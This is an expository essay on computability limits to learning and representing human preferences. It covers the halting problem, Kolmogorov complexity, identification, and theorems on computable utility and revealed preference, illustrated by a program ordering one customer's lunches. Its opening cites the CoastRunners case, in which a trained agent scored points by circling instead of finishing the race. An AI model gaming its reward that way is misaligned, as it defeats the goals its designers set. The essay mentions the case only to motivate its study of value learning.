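# Computability limits on learning and representing human preferences

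## What has to be learned, and the kinds of limit that can stand in the way

Value learning is the attempt to work out what people want and state it in a form a machine can act on. One reason to try is that goals written by hand tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles. If designers cannot write the goal down correctly, perhaps a machine can infer it from what people choose and say. Three bodies of theory help determine how well this can work: computability theory (what any program can calculate), learning theory (how much data a learner needs) and the theory of inverse reinforcement learning (what can be inferred about goals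 from behaviour).

### One customer's lunches

Suppose a program spends a month recording what one customer, Nadia, picks for lunch in a canteen. The next month she will have no time to choose, and the program must order for her.

At a minimum, the program needs a *preference relation*, an ordering of the dishes that records, for any two, which one Nadia prefers or that she likes them equally. The ordering should be complete, with no pair left unranked, and transitive, so that if she prefers curry to soup and soup to salad, she prefers curry to salad. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values of language models, calls preferences that meet both conditions "coherent". Given a coherent ordering of a finite menu, anyone can write down a *utility function*, which gives each dish a number so that preferred dishes get higher numbers. Curry, soup and salad could get 3, 2 and 1, or 300,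 7 and −4, since only the order matters.

The gaps between the numbers matter when the options involve chance. Suppose the program must choose between a certain soup and an order that brings curry or salad with equal odds. The numbers 3, 2, 1 give both options the same average, while 300, 7, −4 give the gamble an average of 148 against 7 for the soup. If Nadia ranks gambles by their average utility, which makes her an expected utility maximizer, her choices among gambles determine the numbers except for the zero point and the unit.

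Completeness is a stronger demand than it looks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a utility function summing up a person's values presupposes that distinct values are always commensurable. Nadia may enjoy lamb and also object to eating it, with no settled way to weigh one against the other. Her preferences then don't rank lamb against lentils, and the numbers the program assigns to them imply a comparison only because the format requires one.

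Each lunch also affects later ones. Curry is less enjoyable on the fourth day running, and money spent on Monday is gone by Friday. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses a definition in which the agent observes a state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the action taken. Here the state might consist of the date, yesterday's dish and the balance on Nadia's canteen card, and the action is her order. A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action (Armstrong and Mindermann keep it between −1 and 1), and in the model the agent pursues the sum of these numbers over time. A *policy* is the rule that fixes what the agent does in each state or, in more general versions, after each history of actions and observations.

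Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for the link between the reward function and behaviour, which in Nadia's case is whatever turns her wants into her orders, including her habits and lapses.

Replaying last month's orders isn't enough, because next month's menu will have new dishes. It would also repeat Nadia's mistake on the 12th, when she misread the board and ended up with liver.

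### What a program can compute

To prove that no program can do some job, one needs a definition of "program" that covers all programs. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936, the *Turing machine*. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. A finite table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, based on its current state and the symbol it is scanning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example that amounts to two rules on an empty tape. In state 1, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2, it writes 1, moves right and goes to state 1. It therefore prints 0101… for ever.

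The definition puts no limit on time or tape. This makes negative results strong, because if no Turing machine can compute a function, no computer anyone could build can compute it either. This inference relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. The thesis has no proof, since the idea of a step-by-step procedure is informal, but nobody has found a counterexample.

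A machine's rule table is a finite text, so one machine can take another's rules as input. Turing used this to show that some well-posed questions have no general method of solution. The best known is the *halting problem*, which is to decide, given the text of any program and an input, whether the program will ever stop. If some program H always gave the right answer, a programmer could build a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, running for ever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist.

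A function is *computable* if some program, given any input, halts and outputs the function's value. If the value is a real number, the program need only output an approximation as close as requested. The number π is computable in this sense, although no program can finish printing all its digits.

Some functions do not meet this standard but can be approximated from one side. Let h be 1 for a program that halts and 0 for one that does not. We can estimate h by running the program and guessing 0 until it halts, then changing the guess to 1. The guess can only rise, and it is eventually correct, but while it is 0, nobody can tell whether it is final. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are *lower semicomputable*, and those that can be approximated from above are *upper semicomputable*. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) state that a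 function with both properties is computable, since we can run the two approximations side by side and stop when the gap between them is small enough.

*Kolmogorov complexity* is the standard example of an approach from above. The complexity C(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that prints x. If Nadia ate soup every Monday, curry every Tuesday and so on through the year, a short loop prints her whole log. If she rolled dice, a program can do little better than list the meals. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, reproduces the proof that no program computes C. In outline, suppose one did. A second program could then search for the first string with complexity of at least one billion bits, and print it. But this second program consists of the supposed calculator, a few lines of search and the number one billion, which takes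 about 30 bits to write. It would be far shorter than a billion bits, and yet it would print a string that no program so short can print. (If the calculator happens to be huge, a larger target number has the same effect.)

C(x) can still be approximated. One way is to run every program up to slightly more than the length of x for t steps and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As t grows, this estimate can only fall, and it eventually reaches C(x). There is no general way to tell when it has done so, and Vitányi adds that for every t the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings.

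A weaker property is *limit computability*, which means that a program's successive guesses converge on the right value but may rise and fall along the way. The difference in complexity between two lunch logs is an example. Each time the search finds a shorter program for one of the logs, the estimated difference rises or falls, depending on which log it is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare this to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any point and get a provisional answer, which will be close if the program ran long enough, but there is no way to know whether it did. Ordinary machines cannot approach anything above this level, so Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as the minimum requirement for any ideal of a perfect agent, including AIXI, Hutter's own ideal reward-maximizer.

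### Five kinds of limit

Uncomputability is only one of the things that could defeat the canteen's program, and in practice seldom the one that bites.

**No algorithm exists.** Suppose the canteen's customers were programs, and the learner had to decide from a customer's code whether it would ever order fish. For any program p, one can write a customer that runs p one step at a time, ordering soup every day until p halts and fish after that. A general method for deciding this for every customer would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

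**Two answers can fit the data equally well.** Suppose fish was on the menu only on days when curry was too, and Nadia chose curry each time. Her log is equally consistent with her ranking fish above soup or below it. Economists have long treated this as a separate problem. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps: from the observations to the probability distribution that produced them, and from that distribution to the parameters of the underlying behaviour. The second step is the identification problem. Manski (2024), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, quotes Koopmans's description of it as a question about the limits that inference runs into even when observations never run out. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, up to harmless changes such as a different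 unit of measurement.

A more varied menu would resolve the ambiguity about the fish, but some ambiguities would remain whatever the menu. A customer who loves curry and reliably picks what she loves makes the same choices as one who hates curry and reliably picks what she hates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observing the customer in more environments does not resolve this kind of ambiguity, and that only "normative" assumptions about her reward function or her rationality will.

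**Too many samples are needed.** Twelve dishes make 66 pairs, so at one pair each working day the program needs more than three months to see every pair once, and several times that if Nadia is fickle. Learning theorists call a class of functions *PAC-learnable* if one can bound in advance the number of samples needed to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability. For some questions, no such bound exists. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. If the alarm is going to ring, an observer who waits long enough will hear it, but however long the machine has been silent, the observer can't rule out that it will ring later.

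**Too much computation is needed.** With 12 dishes and 20 working days, there are about 3.8 × 10²¹ possible monthly plans. A computer that scored every plan, at a billion per second, would take some 120,000 years. Structure in the problem can shorten this enormously. If Nadia's enjoyment depends only on today's dish and yesterday's, a program can work backwards from the last day, keeping the best continuation for each dish, and finish in fewer than 3,000 comparisons. Much of the Markov decision process's popularity comes from allowing shortcuts of this kind. Algorithms solve it in a number of steps that grows as a power of the problem's size. But planning becomes undecidable when part of the state is hidden (Nadia's appetite, say) and the future is endless, according to results that Leike and Hutter cite.

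**The assumed model of the person is wrong.** Learners commonly assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a consistency parameter β. For two dishes,

P(curry) = e^(β·u(curry)) / (e^(β·u(curry)) + e^(β·u(soup))).

If Nadia chose curry on 15 of the 20 days when both curry and soup were available, the odds are three to one, and the program estimates that β times the difference in utility is about ln 3, or 1.1. But suppose Nadia prefers soup and chose curry only because its queue was shorter, a factor the model leaves out. Another two hundred lunches at the same ratio would narrow the uncertainty around 1.1 without bringing the estimate closer to the truth. This is *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed chooser and the real one. It is the easiest of the five limits to overlook because the calculation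 runs smoothly and returns a precise number.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sort such theorems similarly in *Impossibility Results in AI*. Their classes of deduction, indistinguishability, induction and intractability correspond roughly to the first four limits here, and they place a result on "limits on preference deduction" under indistinguishability. Their remaining class, tradeoffs, contains results such as Arrow's theorem on combining many people's rankings, which do not apply to a single customer. They have no class for misspecification, perhaps because it is more a risk in any proposed solution than a theorem about a problem.

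The important question about a limit is what would remove it. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, describes methodology as the study of which conclusions follow from which combinations of assumptions and data. Once computation is added, we can ask of every result whether the limit would be removed by unlimited computation, by unlimited observation of the same kind, or by a further assumption or another kind of evidence. "Unlimited computation" here means an ordinary machine with all the time and memory it can use, but no oracle that answers halting questions.

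| Limit | Unlimited computation | Unlimited observation | A further assumption or other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm exists | No | No | Yes, if it narrows the range of cases |
| The data cannot tell two answers apart | No | No | Yes |
| Too many samples needed | No | Yes | Often, by ruling out candidates |
| Too much computation needed | Yes | Seldom | Often, by adding structure |
| The assumed model is wrong | No | No, and confidence in the error grows | Yes, if the new assumption is truer |

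The last column is the least secure, since an assumption removes a limit only if the assumption is true. Vitányi gives the example of file compressors, which put an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity but don't show how far that bound is from the true value. If we assume that natural data contain no regularities like those in the digits of π, which look random though a short program can print them, then a good compressor's bound is close to the true value. This assumption is plausible for most files, but nobody can check it for a given file.

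### The lookup table

One could argue that uncomputability cannot matter for human preferences at all, because any function with a finite number of possible inputs is computable. A program can store every input next to its output and look the answer up. Twelve dishes make 4,095 possible menus, so a table with 4,095 rows can give Nadia's choice from each. Her choices are computable even if nobody knows the entries, because computability requires only that a correct program exist.

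Even the halting problem is computable when restricted to a single program. The right answer is either "yes" or "no", so one of two trivial programs, which print those words, gives it. But no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. Uncomputability therefore always concerns an infinite domain, or a single method meant to serve infinitely many cases. Leike and Hutter encounter this with agents that have a fixed lifetime. Only finitely many policies differ within that lifetime, so a finite number of bits encodes the best one, and it is trivially computable. To get an interesting result, they have to treat the lifetime as an input and look for one procedure that works for every lifetime.

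An infinite domain does not guarantee a computability problem. In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2022) study a chooser who faces an endless sequence of options drawn from a finite set, such as dishes on a conveyor belt, and who must always decide after seeing finitely many of them. They prove that some fixed number of dishes is then enough for every sequence. Suppose there were no such number. Then there would be infinitely many sequences with longer and longer decision times. Infinitely many of these would share a first dish, infinitely many of those would share a second, and so on. The shared dishes would form a sequence on which the chooser never decides, which contradicts the assumption that the chooser always does. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite memory, can therefore carry out any such rule. The theorem does not cover the rule "take fish if it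 ever comes", because the chooser would wait forever on a belt without fish.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies the table argument to conversation. He allows two people a generous 10²⁰ bits of exchange and imagines a table that lists what one of them would say next after every possible history of their conversation. The table is finite, so the function is computable. Nadia's life and senses are also finite, so her complete policy, over every sequence of menus and everything else she could ever perceive, is computable by the same reasoning. A claim that a mortal person's behaviour is uncomputable is therefore either mistaken or about something other than behaviour.

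One difficulty with the table argument is the size of the table. If Nadia's choice depends on all the menus she has seen that month, a table for 20 days needs about 10⁷² rows. Aaronson makes the general point with a problem that Kurt Gödel raised in a letter of 1956. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, but a program can decide whether it has a proof of at most n symbols by trying all 2ⁿ strings. At n = 1,000, the stars will have burnt out long before the search ends. Making the problem finite replaces a limit of computability with a limit of computational resources, and someone waiting for an answer would find the two hard to tell apart. A program shorter than the table may well exist, and Aaronson notes that one does if the brain works like an efficient computer. But the table argument doesn't help us find it, and a value-learning method has to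 work for customers its designers have never met, so we again need one procedure that covers them all.

The gap between what people do and what they want is more serious. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano assumes a learner with no algorithmic limitations and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must then find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open. A perfect model of Nadia's behaviour permits perfect imitation, including the liver on the 12th. Improving on her own ordering requires a separate account of which choices were mistakes, because the table does not record this.

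A person can also have preferences over infinitely many outcomes. Nadia will face only finitely many menus in her life, but for any length of future her town might have, she can prefer a longer one. A finite table can't list an ordering of infinitely many outcomes, and whether a program can assign numbers that match the ordering is no longer a trivial question.

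## When a preference ordering has a computable utility function

A canteen that sells rice by weight offers infinitely many possible portions. Suppose Nadia always wants more rice. Weight in kilograms is then a very simple utility function for her, but no program can always tell whether she likes two portions equally.

To see why, take any program p and consider a portion of x kilograms of rice, where x is 2⁻ⁿ if p halts at step n and 0 if p never halts. The number x is computable, because we can approximate it to within 2⁻ᵏ by running p for k steps and outputting 2⁻ⁿ if it has halted by then, or 0 if it hasn't. Nadia prefers more rice to less, so she is indifferent between x and an empty plate exactly when p never halts. A program that could decide indifference for every pair of portions would therefore solve the halting problem.

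A program can confirm any strict preference in finite time, but it can't confirm every tie. If x is greater than 0, the program can compute x more and more precisely until the margin of error excludes 0. If x equals 0, that calculation never ends.

The difficulty arises only with exact ties. Given a tolerance of one milligram, a program can always finish with a true answer, either "x is more than zero" or "x is less than a milligram". It computes x to within a quarter of a milligram and checks whether the result is above or below half a milligram. What a learner can compute about preferences therefore depends largely on whether the task requires settling exact ties.

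### Choice rules that no machine can carry out

Kramer (1967) proved in *An Impossibility Result Concerning the Theory of Decision-Making* that no finite automaton can choose the best item from every menu when there are infinitely many possible alternatives. Each menu is a finite list of names on a tape. The automaton has a fixed, finite memory, moves back and forth along the tape, and must print the name of the best item.

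Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, reproduces the proof. When the automaton enters a name, it either leaves from one end in some state or never leaves. A table can list this outcome for each end and state in which it might enter. With s states, there are at most (2s + 1)²ˢ such tables, which is 117,649 for an automaton with three states, so infinitely many alternatives must share a table. When the automaton chooses between two of these alternatives, its output always has the same length L. An alphabet of B symbols has only Bᴸ strings of that length, so among more than Bᴸ of these alternatives, two must have the same printed name.

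Kramer's result depends on limited memory. It does not apply to a Turing machine, which can compare two names of any length because its tape can hold both. It also does not apply to the automata of Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, because their options come from a finite set.

Lewis wanted a result for Turing machines and for a continuum of alternatives, the usual setting in consumer theory. The alternatives are bundles of goods in computable quantities, drawn from a set that is bounded, closed and convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The menus are sets whose membership a program can decide. A computable function represents the preferences, and the choice rule picks the highest-scoring items on each menu.

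Lewis distinguishes between representing such a rule and realising it. Representing it requires separate programs that generate the alternatives, the menus and the sets of chosen items. Realising it requires a single program that also matches each menu with the right set of choices. He proves that every non-trivial rule of this kind can be represented but none can be realised, and he therefore calls rational choice "recursively unsolvable". A journal version followed in 1985.

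The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, and Lewis's illustration of it is hard to accept. The alternatives are the whole numbers, the chooser prefers larger ones, and the menus are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and so on. Lewis concludes that no program can carry out this rule, but a very short program can read each menu and print the last number. The difficulty in his general proof seems to come from how bundles are coded as numbers. The proof depends on deciding whether an arbitrary number is a valid code for some bundle in the chosen sets, which is hard regardless of anyone's preferences.

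A simpler argument gives a sounder result of the same type. Suppose again that larger numbers are better. For any program p, let the menu contain 0, and also n if p halts at step n. The menu never has more than two items, and a program can check whether a given number is on it by running p for that many steps. But the best item is 0 exactly when p never halts, so no program can choose correctly from every menu of this kind. The difficulty comes from how the menu is described, since a program given a written list of the items could pick the largest.

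Lewis's sequel, *Relatively Recursive Rational Choice* (1981), estimates how unsolvable his choice rules are. Lewis argues that realising one is at least as hard as the halting problem for machines with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem, which would put it above limit computability. The simpler example is limit computable, since we can answer 0 until p halts and n from then on. The difference probably comes from the coding of real numbers. To recognise a valid code, one must know that a program will output all of infinitely many approximations, and the difficulty of this problem exactly matches Lewis's lower bound.

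Lewis called his definition of realisation "by no means absolute" and warned against inferring that computable rational choice does not exist as a model of economic behaviour.

### Building a utility function from confirmed preferences

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, asked when a preference ordering has a utility function that a program can compute. Their consumer ranks bundles of goods in computable, non-negative quantities. They call a strict preference computable if there is a program that takes programs for two bundles x and y and outputs 1 exactly when x is strictly better than y. When x is not better, the program may run for ever, so it must confirm strict preferences but need not detect ties.

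They proved that every computable strict preference on this space has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function represents a computable strict preference. The result later appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* as *Computable preference and utility*. The second half is easy to prove, because a program can confirm that x is preferred to y by computing both utilities more and more precisely until their margins of error no longer overlap.

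The textbook constructions of a utility function don't help with the first half, because they require knowing which bundles are tied. Richter and Wong avoid this requirement in three steps.

1. A program searches through bundles with rational quantities and builds an endless list of reference bundles. It adds one only after confirming that it is strictly better or worse than each bundle already listed. The search ensures that whenever x is better than y, some reference bundle lies strictly between them.
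2. The program gives each reference bundle a fraction between 0 and 1, in the same order as the preferences. A newcomer that ranks between bundles with 1/4 and 1/2 might get 3/8.
3. To find the utility of a bundle x, the program compares x with all the reference bundles in parallel. Every reference bundle that turns out to be better supplies an upper bound, and every one that turns out to be worse supplies a lower bound. The program stops when the bounds are as close as requested.

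If x ties with a reference bundle, that comparison never ends, but the reference bundles just above and just below it still give the bounds. The last step works because a quantity is computable if we can approximate it from both sides.

Some preference orderings have no computable utility function. Suppose Nadia cares first about the amount of curry and considers the bread only to break a tie. She must choose between a roll without curry and x kilograms of curry without a roll, where x again depends on whether p halts. She prefers the roll exactly when p never halts, and no program can confirm that in every case. Her strict preference is therefore not computable, so by the theorem she has no computable utility function. She still has an ordinary utility function. Each computable bundle has a program, so the bundles can be arranged in a sequence, and Georg Cantor's method can assign numbers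 to them one by one to match any complete and transitive ordering.

The curry example also violates continuity, which Richter and Wong derive from computability. Continuity means that if x is better than y, then bundles close enough to x are also better than bundles close enough to y. Roughly, a program that confirms a preference in finite time has read only finitely many digits, so its answer can't depend on later ones. Economists often assume continuity for convenience, but here it follows from requiring that a program can verify the preferences.

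*A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) had already shown that the classical theorem on the existence of utility functions can fail in a computable setting. The two results are consistent only because they start from different assumptions.

### The best bundle may be out of reach

Once the program has Nadia's utility function, it must spend her money by finding the affordable bundle with the highest utility, given prices and a budget. Richter and Wong point out that a computable utility function on a computable budget set need not have a computable maximiser. They trace this fact to the logician Georg Kreisel in 1958.

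The reason is that a program can list open intervals that together contain every computable number, even though their lengths add up to at most 1. On a line two units long, these intervals must leave some points uncovered, and every uncovered point is uncomputable. Let utility equal 1 everywhere on the line except for a small dip inside each interval. Utility then reaches 1 only at uncovered points, so every bundle a program can specify is slightly worse than another such bundle.

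This does little harm in practice, because a program can still find a bundle whose utility is within a millionth of the maximum. But in such cases it can't produce a sequence of bundles that converges to a best one at a known rate, since near-best bundles may be scattered all along the line.

Richter and Wong show that every computable, *quasiconcave* utility function has a computable maximiser in every budget set. Quasiconcavity, a common assumption in economics, means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. If the best bundle is unique, the near-best bundles form a region that shrinks to a point, and a program can track how fast it shrinks. If the best bundle is not unique, the region keeps some width. In one dimension, any rational point inside it is then a maximiser. In higher dimensions, one can fix one coordinate at a rational value and repeat the argument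 with the rest.

No general method can tell which of these cases applies, so the theorem guarantees a program for each budget set but not a single program that works for all of them. If the best bundle is always unique, one program can calculate it from the prices and the budget.

Quasiconcavity is plausible for rice and bread, but less so for curry and custard, because Nadia might enjoy a bowl of either more than a bowl containing half of each.

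### What a log of purchases can establish

So far the program has had access to the preferences themselves. A log of purchases contains less information, but we can infer from it that Nadia prefers bundle A to bundle B if she bought A when she could have afforded B. Suppose curry costs £2 and soup £1, and she spends £4 on two curries when she could have bought two soups. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends £4 on two soups when she could have bought two curries. If she has a single best bundle in each budget set, no utility function fits both purchases. The *Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference* rules out all such cycles, including longer ones in which she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

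Richter and Wong prove that if a shopper always spends the whole budget and a finite log of purchases satisfies this axiom, then some computable utility function generates every purchase in the log. The function can be chosen to be strictly increasing and strictly concave. The proof turns the log into a finite system of linear inequalities with computable coefficients. If such a system has a solution, it has a computable one. So no finite log can show that a consistent shopper's utility function is uncomputable. Many functions can fit the same log, and the number of purchases needed to identify one is a separate question about sample size.

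The equivalence fails for infinite data. Richter and Wong consider a purchasing rule, first described by Leonid Hurwicz and Richter, that gives a shopper's purchase for every combination of prices and income. The rule is computable and satisfies the Strong Axiom. But it reveals that the shopper prefers a bundle x to a bundle y, and prefers y to every bundle in a sequence that converges to x. Any utility function that fits these preferences must therefore be discontinuous at x. Computable functions are continuous, so no computable utility function fits the rule.

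### Measuring utility with gambles

The utilities computed so far give only the order of the options, which is not enough to rank gambles. The classic theorem on ranking gambles is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, which *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves in the proof-checking language Lean. The theorem assumes that preferences over gambles are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they satisfy *independence*. For example, if Nadia likes curry at least as much as soup, she must also like a coin toss between curry and salad at least as much as one between soup and salad. If her preferences satisfy these axioms, she maximises the average of some utility function.

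In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (2024; published in *Synthese* in 2025), Lopez-Wild argues that knowing a utility function exists doesn't by itself help someone predict an agent's choices. The usual proof fixes two reference options and uses the fact that any option ranked between them ties with exactly one mixture of the two. It gives no method for finding that mixture, so Lopez-Wild supplies one.

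His theorem covers a wide range of outcomes, including all real numbers, and every probability distribution over them. Besides independence and a condition that no gamble is infinitely better or worse than another, he assumes that the preferences are "computable continuous". This means that for each *simple gamble* (one with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities), a program can list everything strictly better and everything strictly worse, in the form of small regions around other simple gambles. As in Richter and Wong's definition, the program doesn't have to detect ties. Under these assumptions, the preferences have a computable utility function, unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

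The construction treats the preference relation as an oracle, which the program can query without access to its inner workings. Suppose soup has utility 0, curry has utility 1, and Nadia ranks lasagne between them. The program asks her to compare lasagne with two gambles at the same time. One gives curry with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, and both give soup otherwise. She may never answer if lasagne ties exactly with a gamble, but it can't tie with both, so she will answer at least one of the questions. If she prefers lasagne to the first gamble, for example, its utility is above 1/3. Whichever answer comes first, it rules out at least a third of the range. The program then repeats the step with two new gambles that divide the remaining range, and after 20 rounds that range is at most about 0.0003 wide.

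For a dish worse than soup or better than curry, the program uses the dish as one outcome of the gamble and compares the gamble with whichever of soup or curry ranks in the middle. If a gamble with a 3/4 chance of curry and a 1/4 chance of liver is exactly as good as soup, the utility of liver is −3. Here too, the program narrows in on the balance point from both sides, without having to determine whether it has reached it exactly.

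The utility function must be bounded to cover every probability distribution. If it were unbounded, some gambles would have infinite or undefined expected utility. Outcomes that are themselves infinite histories raise further difficulties.

Lopez-Wild proves a partial converse. If a computable utility function is defined on a *computably compact* set of outcomes, the preferences it generates satisfy all his conditions. Whenever a program lists regions that together cover such a set, another program can find a point in the list by which the regions so far already cover it. The set of portions between zero and one kilogram is computably compact, but the set of all real numbers is not. He leaves open whether the converse holds without compactness. His proof uses compactness only to bound the utility function, so the argument seems to work for any bounded computable function, with some large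 whole number as the bound.

The theorem applies only to gambles with known odds. For an election or a stock price, the program would also need Nadia's degrees of belief. Lopez-Wild's follow-up paper, *Computable Qualitative Probability*, gives an algorithm that computes probabilities from a person's ordering of events by how likely they seem. Leonard Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities together from choices, and Lopez-Wild leaves a computable version to future work.

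### Why the results do not conflict

Lewis begins with a computable function that represents the preferences, which is roughly what Richter and Wong show how to build. The unsolvable problems arise later, when a program has to turn utilities into exact choices, because no program can decide in general whether two computable real numbers are equal. If the utilities of two dishes agree in their first million digits, a program that has compared only those digits can't rule out a difference in the next one.

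More computation would not let a program always choose exactly the best dish, but Nadia can avoid this limit by accepting any dish whose utility is within a small tolerance of the best. A program can always find such a dish on a written menu by computing every utility precisely enough, and she loses at most the tolerance in utility.

The positive results all exclude inconsistent preferences, which are harder to handle. Richter and Wong assume that if x is better than y, then any third bundle is either worse than x or better than y, which makes ties transitive. But Nadia probably can't tell 100 grams of rice from 101, or 101 from 102, and so on up to 150, which she clearly prefers to 100. Lewis assumes that people always choose the highest-ranked available items in one fixed ordering. A customer who takes soup when curry, soup and salad are available, but curry when the salad has run out,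 is not following such an ordering.

Completeness causes a further problem when we consider computation. If Nadia hasn't answered yet, she may need more time, the dishes may be tied, or she may have no way to compare them. A classical theorem that assumes completeness rules out the last possibility. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) distinguishes inability to compare from indifference and proves a version of the expected utility theorem in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Other theorems, such as the one in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (Elliott, 2017), make weaker assumptions about people's rationality.

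The lasagne procedure gives no warning when its assumptions fail. Suppose Nadia's answers shift with her mood. The program only asks about gambles within the range her earlier answers left open, so her answers cannot contradict each other. After 20 rounds it reports the utility of lasagne to three decimal places, whether or not she has a stable preference.

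## Utility functions over endless futures

Suppose we ask Nadia about the future of her town instead of her lunch. An outcome is now a history with one symbol for each day, and each symbol stands for one of finitely many things that can happen in a day. The history never ends, so no program can read all of it.

A program can still estimate the utility of a history from its beginning. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) calls a utility function computable if a program can read longer and longer beginnings of a history and output lower and upper bounds on its utility that converge on the true value. Suppose the bounds are 0.01 apart after 400 days. The program has read nothing else, so the bounds must hold for every history that begins with the same 400 days, and the utilities of those histories differ by at most 0.01.

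The same argument works for any history and any tolerance, so a computable utility function must be *continuous*. This means that some finite number of days at the start of a history determines its utility to within the tolerance, whatever happens afterwards.

Each day has only finitely many possibilities, so a single number of days, or horizon, works for all histories. The argument is the same as for Bhardwaj and Chatterjee's conveyor belt. A function with such a horizon for every tolerance is *uniformly continuous*. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a procedure that finds a horizon for any computable utility function. The procedure tries each number of days in turn, runs the program on every possible beginning of that length, and stops when every run finishes without reading another day.

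Discounted sums are the standard example. If Nadia rates each day between 0 and 1, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, all the days after day H add at most 10 × 0.9ᴴ to her total utility. The days after day 66 add less than 0.01.

### The button

Suppose the town square has a button, and Nadia gives a history utility 1 if someone ever pushes it and 0 if nobody does. No program can compute this utility function. Given the history in which nobody ever pushes the button, a program asked for the utility to within 1/4 must output a number no greater than 1/4 after reading some finite number of days, k. It will output the same number for a history in which the first push comes on day k + 1, but that history has utility 1.

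More computing power would not help, because the program has no information about days it hasn't read. But it can approach the utility from below by outputting 0 and switching to 1 if it reads about a push, so the function is lower semicomputable. If Nadia wanted the button never to be pushed, her utility function would be upper semicomputable.

If a person wants people to push the button infinitely often, her utility function is not even limit computable. Suppose a program's guesses always converged on the right answer. We could then build a history on which it fails. Nobody pushes the button until the guess falls below 1/2, which must happen eventually if the button stays untouched. Then someone pushes it once, and everyone waits for the guess to fall below 1/2 again. Repeating this forever gives a history with infinitely many pushes, so the guesses should converge on 1, but they fall below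 1/2 infinitely often.

### Values for events instead of histories

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that caring about such a button is a legitimate preference, and that a theory of rational agents shouldn't rule it out. He was criticizing the view that a utility function assigns a number to each possible universe, as described by our best physics, and that an agent must be able to compute that number. The button is a problem for the requirement that the agent can compute the number. Defining utility in terms of physics is also a problem, because an agent would have to redefine its utility function whenever its theory of physics changed, even if it cared only about human welfare.

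Demski's alternative is the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns a probability P and a desirability V to events. For two events that can't both happen, the values must satisfy

V(A or B) = (P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose Nadia gives a new bridge desirability 10 if it opens this year, with probability 0.2, and 6 if it opens next year, with probability 0.3. The event that it opens in one of the two years must then have desirability 7.6. V(A) works like expected utility given A, but it doesn't require starting from the utilities of complete histories. The agent also has to compare only events, whereas the lasagne procedure required Nadia to judge arbitrary gambles. The theory has a following among philosophers. Mongin and Baccelli (2020) report in *Expected Utility, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that Richard Bradley's book *Decision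 Theory with a Human Face* (2017) uses it throughout to reorganise the field and to assess whether expected utility theory demands too much.

The button then causes no trouble for some beliefs. Suppose Nadia thinks the first push comes on day 1 with probability 1/4, on day 2 with probability 1/8 and so on, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that it never comes. After n days without a push, the probability that one will still come is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). This is also the desirability of "no push in the first n days", and a program can easily compute it, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history.

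A later reply to Demski uses a different set of beliefs, in which someone chooses a random program at the beginning of time by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The button is pushed on day n if the program halts at step n. The probability of any finite stretch of this history is computable, because a machine can read at most n coin tosses in n steps. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant Ω, the probability that a random program halts, which is uncomputable.

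To see why, suppose we knew the first n binary digits of Ω. We could run all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that had halted reached the number given by these digits. Any program of n bits or fewer that was still running would never halt, because it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ to the total and push it above Ω. We could therefore solve the halting problem for all programs of up to n bits.

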